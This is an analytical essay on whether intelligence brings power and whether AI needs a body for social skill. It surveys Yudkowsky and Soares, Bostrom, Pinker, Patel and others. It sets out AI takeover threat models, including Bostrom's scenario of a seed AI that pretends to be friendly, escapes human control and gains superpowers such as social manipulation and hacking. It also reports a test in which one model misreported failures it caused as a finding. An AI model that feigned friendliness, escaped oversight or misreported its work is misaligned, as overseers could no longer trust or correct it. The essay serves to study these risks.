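# Does Intelligence Bring Power, and Can AI Be Socially Skilled Without a Body?

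## The question and the terms it turns on

Some researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) fear that a sufficiently advanced system could take control of the world away from humans. One line of reasoning behind that fear runs from intelligence to power, where power means the ability to bring about what one wants in the world, including through other people and against opposition. It goes roughly like this:

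1. AI will exceed humans in intelligence.
2. Intelligence includes, or produces, the practical skills that bring power, skill with people among them.
3. Those skills suffice for dominance, meaning power so great that the rest of the world combined cannot effectively resist it.

If all three premises hold, an advanced AI system could come to dominate the world. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts describes two ways proponents think this could happen. In the fast one, a system destroys humanity through extraordinary skill at designing technology and scheming. In the slow one, it gradually gathers power and resources, because more intelligent agents gain them more easily. Grace doubts the assumption behind both, that an advantage in intelligence eventually outweighs any disadvantage in money, allies or standing. She knows of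 no reason to think it does.

Other critics hold that the world limits what thinking can achieve, however good the thinking is. Still others hold that understanding people takes a human body, so an AI system would lack one of the skills in premise 2. How strong these objections look depends a good deal on what "intelligence" means.

### Three meanings of "intelligence"

A physicist might solve a problem that others in her field had failed to solve for decades, yet be unable to persuade her own department to move a meeting, while a politician who did poorly at school might win five elections and remember the names of every local organiser's children.

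Most people would probably say the physicist is the more intelligent of the two. They would be thinking of narrow intelligence, or book smarts, which is the skill at abstract reasoning and learning that IQ tests and exams measure. According to *The Intelligent Attitude*, a paper on what intelligence tests leave out, the tests have historically covered abilities such as verbal comprehension, quantitative and inductive reasoning, memory, spatial relations and perceptual speed. American university admissions tests such as the SAT correlate with intelligence tests about as highly as intelligence tests correlate with one another, so exam results are a reasonable substitute. None of the abilities listed is a skill at handling people, and by this measure the physicist is easily the more intelligent.

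Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, use the word much more widely. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in *Isn’t intelligence overrated?*, they write that they mean the property that separates humans from mice, and not the one that separates nerds from jocks. This is broad intelligence: everything brains do that separates humans from mice, including social skill, planning and practical judgement. Moving a crowd to tears counts, and so does aiming a rifle. It does not matter how the trick works inside, since Yudkowsky and Soares apply the label to capabilities and not to the processes behind them, as they explain in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*

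Neither the physicist nor the politician clearly has more broad intelligence. Each has more of some parts of it, and the difference between them is small compared with the difference between either of them and a mouse. Still, the politician compares better with the physicist here than under the usual idea of intelligence. An online essay, *intelligence as privilege escalation*, suggests that politicians may be smarter than they seem, because people don't usually think of the mental side of charisma as intelligence.

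The goal-achievement definition comes from AI research. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence, by the count in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), and looked for what they had in common. Most described a property of an agent dealing with its surroundings, tied to success at some goal, and dependent on how well the agent adapts when goals and surroundings change. From these Legg and Hutter, in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), arrived at one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they gave it a mathematical form:

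$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, and μ ranges over a very large set E of environments that a computer could in principle simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in a given environment. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count more than complicated ones. Some psychologists use a version for humans called "successful intelligence", which is the ability to achieve one's goals in real life. *The Revision and Application of Aurora in China*, a paper on a test built around that idea, describes the analytical ability that school tests measure as only one part of successful intelligence, along with creativity and the practical ability to carry ideas out.

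By this standard the politician is probably more intelligent than the physicist. He can get a hospital built, a road laid and a rival's career ended, while she achieves her goals mainly in physics. But some of his success belongs to his office. If he loses an election, he loses much of his ability to achieve goals, although his brain hasn't changed. This becomes a problem when people apply the definition informally and judge intelligence by what someone has managed to get done, because they are then measuring power. By that reading, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarks in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Legg and Hutter's formula avoids the problem because it compares agents across the same set of environments, and the office would be part of the environment.

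### Changing the meaning halfway through

If intelligence is defined narrowly, premise 1 is easy to support. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field with more than 100 contributing experts, that leading AI models already scored over 90% on undergraduate-level examinations in subjects from chemistry to law. In July 2025, models from two companies reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Premise 2 is then harder to support, because we don't yet know whether skill of this kind brings skill with people.

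If "intelligence" is defined broadly, premise 2 is true more or less by definition, because the word then covers the practical skills. But premise 1 becomes a much larger claim, since it now requires AI to surpass humans at judging character and timing a political move as well as at mathematics. And if someone reads the goal-achievement definition informally, as power, premise 1 already contains most of the conclusion.

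An argument that AI will exceed humans in charisma is invalid if "intelligence" changes meaning between its premises. For example, someone might argue that AI beats physicists at examinations and so exceeds humans in intelligence, that intelligence includes charisma, and that AI will therefore exceed humans in charisma. Each premise is plausible on some reading, but the evidence for the first comes from examinations, and the second holds only for broad intelligence.

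The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon found a fault of this type in a related argument, which says that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence because it would escape human control and because any level of intelligence can go with any goal. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) argues that the claim about control requires general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and includes the capacity to reflect on one's goals. The claim about goals requires only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. Müller and Cannon conclude that the argument is invalid because its premises use "intelligence" in different senses. They don't think using the instrumental sense in both premises would make the argument work, since game-playing programs already have superhuman instrumental intelligence, and a chess program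 has no information about anything beyond the board.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that one sense of "intelligence" is enough. He cannot think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal, so he treats all intelligence, including ethical reasoning, as instrumental. Whether that settles his dispute with Müller and Cannon depends partly on whether there are objective moral truths for a machine to discover. Either way, his method of choosing one meaning and keeping to it is sound.

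Defenders of the inference from intelligence to power can do the same, but either choice requires further support. If they choose broad intelligence, examination scores alone no longer support premise 1, so they also need evidence about persuasion, negotiation and judgement. If they choose narrow intelligence, they must show that enough abstract reasoning would produce the other skills, perhaps in the way a gifted student learns an unfamiliar subject from books. Facts about humans and machines can count against this claim about how minds work.

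The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for a mind that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive domains of interest. This leaves open whether the rest of the world, acting together, could resist such a mind. In *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), also on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that neither individual humans nor groups of humans can compete with a superintelligence in any practically important domain, and leave the reasons to a later chapter. Anyone who accepts that as a definition has granted premise 3 before the argument starts, so Bostrom's sense is more useful here.

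### Being able to dominate and wanting to

An AI system that could dominate the world might not want to. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article on *Scientific American*'s blog network, neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, focused mainly on whether AI would want to. They argued that intelligence alone doesn't create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, they wrote, which AI systems never went through.

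The standard answer, which Häggström summarises, is that staying in operation and acquiring resources help with nearly any goal, so a system might seek both without an instinct for either. Both sides can agree that skill and aim are separate. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two generals on opposite sides of a war, who may be equally skilled and want very different outcomes. Zador and LeCun mention ability only in passing, remarking that the people who seek positions of power are rarely the smartest. Unlike their point about instinct, that remark bears on premise 2. The discussion from here on is about ability.

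### What skill with people consists of

Social competence is the ability to understand people and to act on that understanding, whether to persuade, cooperate, negotiate, lead or comfort. The idea that it differs from book smarts is about a century old. In 1920 the psychologist E. L. Thorndike described social intelligence as "the ability to understand and manage men and women, boys and girls" (quoted in *Emotional intelligence*, an article on the history of such concepts). His description combines understanding people with managing them, though it is possible to have one ability without the other.

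Understanding people means working out what they believe, want and feel, which psychologists call theory of mind. Influencing them means changing what they think or do. A shy novelist may understand people very well but have almost no influence on them, and an advertiser can change the habits of millions with a slogan while knowing almost nothing about any one of them. So a test of whether an AI system can guess what a character in a story believes is weak evidence about whether it could persuade a real person.

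Being accepted is different again, because other people decide it. A job candidate can read the interviewers correctly, argue well, and still lose the job to someone the interviewers already know. Grace points out that what a person can do in a society depends greatly on whether others employ, pay or listen to them, and that humans may choose not to do the same for AI. Acceptance matters in private life too. Someone in mourning might find a condolence letter comforting, then put it aside on learning that a program wrote it.

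The channel also matters. Text carries words and perhaps how long a reply took. Voice adds tone, pace and hesitation, and video adds a face and gestures. Physical presence adds touch, a shared room and the chance to do things together, such as carrying a sofa or sitting beside a hospital bed. Embodiment means having a body that senses and acts in the physical world. Only physical presence involves it fully, and a synthetic voice or an on-screen face supplies only part of it. So the objection that AI lacks a body may be strong for nursing but weak for letter-writing.

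AI systems do not cover the four channels equally well. Bengio and colleagues describe systems that generate text, audio, images and video, and robots that can follow an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" in a controlled setting that is new to them. In early 2026 those robots still handled oddly shaped objects and unexpected events badly, and most experts thought general-purpose AI still could not do useful housework.

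### Language models and agents

Most of the AI systems in this debate are built around a large language model, an AI model trained on large amounts of text to perform language tasks such as answering questions, translating or summarising. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that represents its strength.

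In the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word. The training program then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of what actually came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.7 if the model gave the right word a probability of one half and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. As Yudkowsky and Soares explain on the If Anyone Builds It website, a model does best under a logarithmic score when its stated probabilities match its real degree of confidence, whereas a simpler score would reward it for always expressing certainty.

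This stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples. Developers then refine the model, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they reward it for answers people prefer and penalise it for answers people dislike. A model that learns from text alone therefore learns about people from what they wrote and from their reactions to its output. Many newer models also learn from pictures and sound.

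An AI agent is a system that uses tools and takes actions in pursuit of a goal, with little or no human oversight. Developers make one by adding software, called scaffolding, that gives a model a memory, a web browser or control of a computer. The difference between a model and an agent matters for power. A language model without scaffolding can advise a tenant on how to win over a hostile landlord. An agent with an email account can also write to the landlord, keep a record of the replies, look up what happened to the previous tenants, and try a different approach the following week.

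## The view that intelligence includes every skill that brings power

People who doubt premise 2 often point out that nerds don't run the world. Politicians, chief executives and pop stars do better than most physicists by many measures, and plenty of them would fail a physics exam. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, but they reply on the If Anyone Builds It website that charisma comes from the brain, just as engineering talent does, even though much of what makes a person charming happens unconsciously. They think the doubters are picturing the clever character in a film, who plays superb chess but has no common sense.

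### Humans compared with mice

Yudkowsky made the same argument in a much earlier essay by imagining how the ancestors of humans would have looked among the other animals. Predators had claws and teeth, prey had shells, horns and venom, and species evolved counters to each other's weapons. Our ancestors had none of these. Nobody watching would have guessed that their descendants would build fighter jets or edit DNA, since nothing in their bodies could melt metal or take hold of a molecule. Instead of growing better claws than the lion's, humans made spears and later guns, and lions could not compete at making weapons.

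He uses this view to answer people who say that intelligence is no match for a gun, or who ask where an AI system would get money. The first humans had neither guns nor money and produced both by thinking, so he sees no reason to treat them as separate things that a thinker must already have.

How much intelligence seems to matter for power depends a lot on whether we compare humans with each other or with other species. Few chief executives are professors, but all of them are much more intelligent than chimpanzees. Yudkowsky puts the whole range from the village idiot to Einstein inside a small dot on a scale that begins with the amoeba. He thinks a political genius such as Bismarck belongs in the same dot.

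There is a good statistical reason to take this view seriously. A weak link between intelligence and power among humans might mean only that humans are all rather similar in the abilities that count. Similarly, height matters enormously in basketball, but it is a much poorer guide to who scores most among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2016) similarly observes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. He attributes our dominant position to a few capabilities of the human brain that other animals' brains lack.

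But the computer scientist Ernest Davis argues that power did not rise steadily with intelligence as brains evolved. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the superpowers chapter of Bostrom's book, quotes his review of the book. Brains grew far more before humans appeared than afterwards, he says, but the earlier growth brought no comparable jump in power. He asks whether a supercomputer might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse. Elephants have much larger and more complex brains than mice, but mice do not live at their mercy.

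If brain growth alone doesn't explain the rise in human power, culture is the most likely explanation. One participant in the discussion below *Superintelligence 8* notes that changes in human intelligence cannot account for the enormous rise in human capabilities over the last 20,000 years, and credits accumulated knowledge. Another replies that Stone Age humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never managed. Both could well be right. Human brains made it possible to accumulate knowledge, and that knowledge then produced most of the later gains.

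This could help either side. If our power comes mostly from knowledge that millions of people built up and share, a single brilliant mind is less formidable than the comparison with mice implies. But a language model starts with much of what humans have written down, so it would not need another 20,000 years to build up that knowledge.

### Would a larger dose keep paying?

The writer George Hosu objects that a trait can help a species without more of it helping further. Bears survive by being strong, eating almost anything and lasting a long time without food, but a bear three times the size with an even wider diet wouldn't necessarily do better. If no such bear exists, Hosu argues, bears are probably already near their best size. Human intelligence might be near its best level too, and if survival is the goal, he adds, cockroaches will probably outlast us.

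The best answer is that the missing giant bear is evidence about drawbacks as well as benefits. A larger brain needs more food, and a larger head makes birth more dangerous. The human brain already uses about a fifth of the energy the body consumes at rest. If drawbacks like these stopped human brains from growing, extra intelligence might still be very valuable to a machine that runs on grid electricity and isn't limited in size by birth. Cockroaches are also poor evidence about power. Natural selection favors leaving descendants, and cockroaches leave many without having any control over what happens to the rainforest.

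This removes one reason to think that the returns to intelligence have run out, but it doesn't show that they continue. Factors unrelated to brains, such as the time an experiment takes, could still limit them.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

"Every skill that brings power" is vague. Bostrom makes it more definite by picking out six skills especially useful to an AI system trying to take control of the world. The uses below come from *Superintelligence 8*, and the capacities are those that each use seems to require.

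| Superpower | What it would contribute to dominance | Mental capacities it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making the system itself more capable | Programming, mathematics, a sense of which experiments are worth running |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | Forecasting, long-range planning, working out what rivals will do |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, getting people to act as the system wants | Theory of mind, command of language, timing |
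| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping human control | Reading code, patient search, guessing what defenders have overlooked |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport | Scientific reasoning, engineering design, learning from failed trials |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on everything else | Many ordinary job skills, judging what customers want, organising work |

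Narrow intelligence covers much of what intelligence amplification, hacking and technology research require. It covers less of strategizing, which involves guessing how particular people will behave, and even less of social manipulation. Economic productivity takes both narrow intelligence and social skill, since a business needs a working product and customers who trust the seller. So evidence that AI has exceptional book smarts supports some rows of the table much better than others.

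Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if the system far exceeds the rest of civilization combined. This standard is very high, and it rises as other people get better tools. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM 5.3, an AI model whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. This skill is impressive and rather alarming, but it isn't a superpower in Bostrom's sense, because Firefox's own engineers can run the same model.

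The bar also changes which premise is hardest to defend. A system that could out-plan all governments, companies and other AI systems combined would be very hard to resist, so premise 3 looks strong for such a system. It is harder to show that any system would get that far. Being smarter than every individual human wouldn't be enough, for the same reason that the best general can lose to a larger army.

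Bostrom thinks that a patient actor that is careful about existential risks and has no opponents could take over much of the accessible universe with humanity's present intelligence, or with skills that are strong in only a few narrow areas. This doesn't imply that such modest abilities would be enough for an AI system among humans, because it would have opponents, and they would be its main problem.

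### Which skills could stand in for the others

A system would not need all six superpowers at the start. *Superintelligence 8* gives the example of an AI system that starts with strong AI research skills and builds its own social skills. *Superintelligence* (2020), a set of online notes on the same chapter, quotes Bostrom as saying that all other intellectual abilities are within such a system's "indirect reach".

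His takeover scenario depends on this. Researchers build a "seed AI", which gets better at improving itself until it does most of the improving. It may then develop any superpowers it still lacks. It makes a long-term plan while pretending to be friendly, escapes human control if it has to, and then acts in the open.

Intelligence amplification is therefore the most general substitute, because it produces more skill. But a system needs some way to tell whether its new skill works. A computer can often check a proof in seconds, but the system may not know for months whether a person has come to trust it, and may not know until the vote whether its plan to win over a parliament was any good. It could practise on simulated people, but it would learn to handle the simulation, which might not resemble the parliament.

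Social manipulation could replace nearly all the other skills, since someone who can direct other people can use their abilities. A system with this superpower could persuade researchers to improve it, employees to hand over passwords and investors to fund it. It would also be the hardest of the six superpowers to infer from exam results.

Money works in a similar way, because other people grant the power it brings and can withdraw it. Under *Superintelligence 8*, one participant imagines a trading system that gathers a significant share of the world's wealth. Another answers that the world would shut the stock markets permanently before it let one trader become so dominant, and that anyone who wanted shares would have to sign for them in person, on paper.

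The remaining three skills are less flexible. Hacking can bring in money, computers and secrets useful for blackmail, but it can't design a vaccine. Technology research might let a system use force instead of persuasion, but somebody still has to build the weapons and factories it designs. Strategizing produces nothing by itself. It mostly makes the other five skills more effective, and without it a system might waste them.

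The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2021 report on AI systems that seek power, gives a looser list, which includes scientific research, engineering, persuasion and manipulation, and business, military and political strategy. The two lists overlap heavily, although Carlsmith doesn't list AI research separately. His standard is much lower, because he asks only that a system outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power. He also requires that the system make and carry out plans, and that it understand how gaining power over humans would affect those plans. Both conditions are more or less implicit in Bostrom's list.

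Social skill appears on both lists, so neither author thinks science and engineering cover everything that matters.

### From some of these skills to all of them

If every skill in the table is something brains do, and a computer can reproduce what brains do, then a machine could probably have any of those skills. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks of charm as a kind of magic. But a machine with some of the skills won't necessarily have the rest, because two abilities can both depend on the brain without being found together. Brains control breathing as well as mathematical reasoning, yet we don't expect gifted mathematicians to be better at breathing. Some people cannot recognise the faces of their own family but otherwise reason perfectly well.

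The step would be easier if all mental skills drew on one underlying quantity. Some evidence from humans supports this. People who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the others, and psychologists summarise this pattern in a single number called *g*.

The psychologist Steven Pinker accepts *g* but thinks it is the wrong kind of thing to build a superintelligence from. In an essay included in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), he compares *g* to horsepower, which is a meaningful measure but doesn't explain how a car moves. Pinker starts from a version of the goal-achievement definition. He argues that a basketball strategy can be called intelligent only relative to a goal, since a clever strategy for winning is a stupid one for a team trying to lose. The rules matter too, because a strategy that works in the professional game can fail in the college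 game. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expects "better and better gadgets" from AI, and sees no reason why the best driverless car should also be a good babysitter.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, replies that he doesn't need a definition. He imagines a program that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity in a few hours. He then adds sped-up versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker, all working with thousands of copies of one another. Aaronson thinks they would soon be the leading intellectual force on Earth, and that this is enough to call them superintelligent. He grants that they would still have limited ability to manipulate the physical world.

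Pinker answers that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". In the early 1950s Einstein thought that only a world government could keep mankind from destroying itself, and a faster Einstein would have produced the same unworkable advice in seconds. Pinker also doubts that speed would help much with science, because there are so many possible theories that searching them a thousand times faster would hardly matter. Aaronson responds that the program would already have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through those theories, because it simulates Einstein, and that its speed would add to that talent.

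Aaronson seems right about the physics, but Pinker's remark about politics matters more to the question of power. A thousand years of Einstein's thinking might produce a great deal of physics and no workable plan for getting a law through a legislature. To get political skill from Aaronson's method, you would have to include someone who had it. Aaronson's list could easily include Bismarck, and Pinker's argument doesn't rule this out. The argument does show that the skills need a source, and that being very good at one thing doesn't automatically make someone good at another.

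Pinker's prediction of separate gadgets has held up less well. In 2022 he observed that nobody was using GPT-3, then a well-known language model, to answer their email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one. Four years later, Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists widely use language models to review literature, write and code.

The management professor Ethan Mollick tried a wider range of tasks on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 and describes the results in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He asked the model to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a games console, and it worked out how to control the keys and wrote six games. When he asked it to start a business, it screened 22 ideas, chose a service that tells equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to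 produce the first issues. One system did all of this, so the skills do seem to come in bundles. But in many tasks, Mollick still found important areas where the model fell well behind people.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, would expect an AI to have some of the skills that bring power and lack others. They call typical human intelligence "familiar" and artificial intelligence "strange", meaning it combines superhuman abilities with subhuman ones in patterns we aren't used to. Even within one field, a strange intelligence may have a brilliant insight and then make an error that hardly any human would make.

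They define intelligence much as Pinker does, and they deny that anyone can turn it into a single score without arbitrary choices. One person might list every type of task, give each a weight, and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56. Another could choose equally reasonable weights and get a very different number. Legg and Hutter's formula yields a single number only because it fixes the weights in advance.

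Language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests. In humans, a high score may go along with other abilities, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no warrant for assuming the same of a machine. If they are right, anyone who infers that an AI has all these skills because it excels at some is relying on a human correlation that no one has checked in machines.

By the same reasoning, a ridiculous mistake doesn't show that an AI system is weak overall, any more than a brilliant exam result shows that it is strong overall. For example, people can cause an image-recognition program to mislabel a picture by altering it in ways no human would notice. Some critics take this as proof that the program understands nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments in which such programs responded consistently to features of the image that humans cannot see. Humans also make mistakes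 when they see optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence.

They go further and predict that humans will probably keep an advantage at some tasks as long as our architecture differs from AI's. Their argument supports this less well. The difference in architecture is a reason to expect an AI's abilities to be uneven, but even a very uneven AI could be above the human level at every task.

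### How uneven current systems are

Tests by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, show some of this unevenness. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude Fable 5.2 set a record with a score of 174 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, a 17-point gap between two models that scored about the same on the index.

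In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and struggle to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the test, in which models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needed judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it allowed them too little text to work with, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models, although its own set-up had caused them. Claude Fable 5.1 put too much information in a graph, despite having many examples of Epoch's house style to follow. But it made basic charts so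 reliably that Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round, each averaging 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about six weeks, while OpenAI's newer model did no better on Epoch's tasks than its older one. The gaps can apparently close quickly, but they can also remain while a model's benchmark scores improve.

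The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains of a gap closer to social skill in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). He thinks GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. This is one commentator's impression. Still, working out what someone wants is basic to understanding people, and a system that often got it wrong would be a poor manipulator.

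Epoch's tasks are desk work at a research organisation, such as coding, graphic design and project planning, so they reveal little about whether a model could calm an angry customer or hold a coalition together. Mollick's yardstick for general intelligence, being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, also excludes interacting with other people. These results therefore show unevenness mainly in the parts of Bostrom's table that rely on book smarts. If abilities vary this much among office tasks, it would be rash to infer skill at social manipulation from them. Experiments on persuasion are better evidence.

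### Systems that have the whole set

Yudkowsky and Soares have a fair reply to these objections. Their argument concerns systems with the full range of abilities, so a model that draws cluttered graphs is no more a counterexample than a mouse is. They claim that if a machine had much more broad intelligence than we do, it would also have charisma and political judgement, and neither Pinker nor Chilson and Schwitzgebel refute that.

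But a conditional claim leaves open whether anyone will build such a machine. Developers can train a system most easily on work that a computer can grade, which may partly explain why models are better at clearly defined tasks. Progress might stay uneven in this way for a long time. Enough skill at research might also let a system acquire all the other skills, as Bostrom expects, but this is a prediction about how learning works, and no definition of intelligence can establish it. Even a system with all the skills would have to exceed the rest of civilization combined before its skills became superpowers.

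An AI system could also attempt a takeover without having every skill that brings power. If it were far better than everyone at hacking and technology research but badly misread people, it might fail to take power, but it could do a great deal of damage while trying.

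## The view that power comes from position, trust and organisation

Some critics think intelligence isn't enough to bring power, because a person's power comes mostly from their place among other people. A system that was good at everything in Bostrom's table would still start out with no official position, no bank account and nobody who took orders from it.

### Patel's argument from authority

In May 2026 Patel described the awkward conversation behind his remark about Stalin. He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and the other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel thinks such people are obviously clever and competent, but that people who imagine a superintelligence don't picture someone with more of Trump's qualities.

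Narrow intelligence doesn't explain power any better, because the most powerful people don't have the most of it. Patel suspects that extreme power correlates even less with narrow intelligence than with height, though he gives no figures.

Patel himself thinks power comes from having the authority and trust to get a great many people to cooperate. Trump's orders take effect because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives its president a lot of authority. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading guides to power because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning. Even in Diplomacy, a board game about alliances between the great powers of Europe, players never have to persuade their own armies to march.

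Intelligence can bring power to a group while doing little for the person who has it. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine, but he died in poverty and was buried in an unmarked grave. Britain had many people like him, and they helped it build a global empire. Patel, drawing on the economist Garett Jones, thinks smarter societies save more, cooperate more and can make things like semiconductors. So he expects automated firms, in which AI does the work of managers as well as staff, to outcompete everyone else by ordinary capitalist means. He doesn't expect a single AI to win by outthinking everybody.

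One reader asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Presumably not, and this is a fair objection to anyone who thinks intelligence hardly matters, but Patel's claim is more modest. He allows that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. He only doubts that the way AI systems are now getting smarter, by training on coding and other economically valuable tasks, does much to produce them.

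### The king's ten sons

Hosu makes a similar point with a story about a king whose throne will go to the bravest and smartest of his ten sons. More than a million of the king's 100 million subjects are braver and smarter than that son, but nobody considers them for the throne. Hosu's figure may be low. If the sons were a random sample of the population, and one scale could rank everybody, we should expect about nine million subjects to outrank the best son.

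Someone who watched only the ten princes would conclude that ability decides who becomes king, because among them it does. Hosu thinks we make the same mistake when we see that powerful people tend to be bright and conclude that intelligence decides who gets power. Powerful people also came from a very small pool of candidates, and getting into that pool may have mattered more than being bright.

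His modern example is an AI system that trades 20% better than anyone on Wall Street. He thinks this would be pretty irrelevant, because the best trader will work for a bank like Goldman Sachs, with billions to trade, inside information and influence over the regulators. To get that job, one has to trade well and also be the kind of person the boss likes. But Goldman Sachs could rent the system and have it trade with the bank's billions, although the bank would keep the profits.

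Hosu grants that some places choose their powerful people from a wider pool than others. People outside the line of succession have also always found ways to gain power. Thomas Cromwell, whose father was a blacksmith and brewer, ran much of the English government for Henry VIII. But his power came from the king, and when the king turned against him in 1540, he lost it and was beheaded.

### Keys and locks

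*Intelligence as privilege escalation* distinguishes inherent power, which is part of the person, from granted power, which exists because other people or institutions recognise the holder. Cromwell had granted power, which includes office, ownership and legal authority.

According to the essay, granted power often works like a key. A rich woman controls her fortune because banks and companies respond to her passwords, fingerprints and signature. These are her own, but they are useful only because somebody built locks to fit them. Manners can also be keys. Golf is expensive and takes a lot of free time to learn, so playing it well helps members of an elite recognise each other. The essay gives this as the reason Donald Trump and Joe Biden argued on national television about who was the better golfer.

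In computing, privilege escalation means gaining access rights that nobody meant you to have, as when a guest user finds a flaw that lets him act as the administrator. The essay treats intelligence as a general ability to do this. Intelligence helps an intruder find a way around a password, such as a badly written program or a careless employee. It doesn't help him guess a random password of twelve letters and digits, which has about 3 × 10²¹ possible values, all equally likely.

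The essay also suggests that power grows roughly in proportion to the power one already has. In symbols, with P for power and k for a growth rate,

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = kP, \qquad P(t) = P_0 e^{kt}$$

Two rivals with the same k keep the same ratio of power however long they compete. A newcomer can catch up only by growing faster. Suppose an AI system starts with $10,000 and doubles it every year, while a company with $10 billion takes ten years to double its assets. The company starts with a million times as much money, a lead of about 20 doublings. The system closes that gap by nine-tenths of a doubling each year, so even with this very fast growth it needs about 22 years to draw level, which gives other people time to notice.

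A system that could escalate its privileges would not have to wait for people to grant them. According to the essay, a mind far enough ahead of everyone else might make such a jump, for example by inventing nanotechnology and covering the planet with solar panels and computers. The essay leaves open whether any individual has made such a drastic jump since humans began to allocate resources by privilege. Humans did something similar to chimpanzees, but our ancestors had no passwords or title deeds to get past, and the jump may become harder as people protect more of the world in these ways. The essay suggests that both sides may be biased, since world leaders rose by accumulating privileges and may underrate ingenuity, while the self-taught outsiders who worry about AI may overrate it.

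Hacking is a good substitute for granted power over machines but a much poorer one for granted power over people. A bank's computer accepts commands from anyone who has the password, so a thief who has it gets full use of the computer. A colonel who receives a strange order, however, can ring the general to check it. An army or a company gives up some of this protection if it lets software carry out orders without a human check.

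### Shared knowledge

The same view can explain how humans came to dominate other animals. Joseph Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success*, credits a collective intelligence that grew out of our cultural and social natures. Collins's (2016) review, *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success*, reports that a trained chimpanzee will often remember the order of ten digits flashed briefly on a screen better than a human does. Chimpanzees can also settle on the best strategy sooner than we do in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. Collins doubts whether chimpanzees equal us in raw brain power. The two laboratory tasks are weak evidence that they do, since neither requires language or long-range planning.

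The evidence about groups is better. According to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), Henrich cites studies of traditional tools in Polynesia and Oceania to support his claim that larger and better-connected populations build up know-how faster. He also thinks our capacity for culture is a specialised product of natural selection, not just a by-product of intelligence. If so, a machine that reasoned well would not automatically be good at learning from others. This concern applies less to language models, because they learn mostly from human writing.

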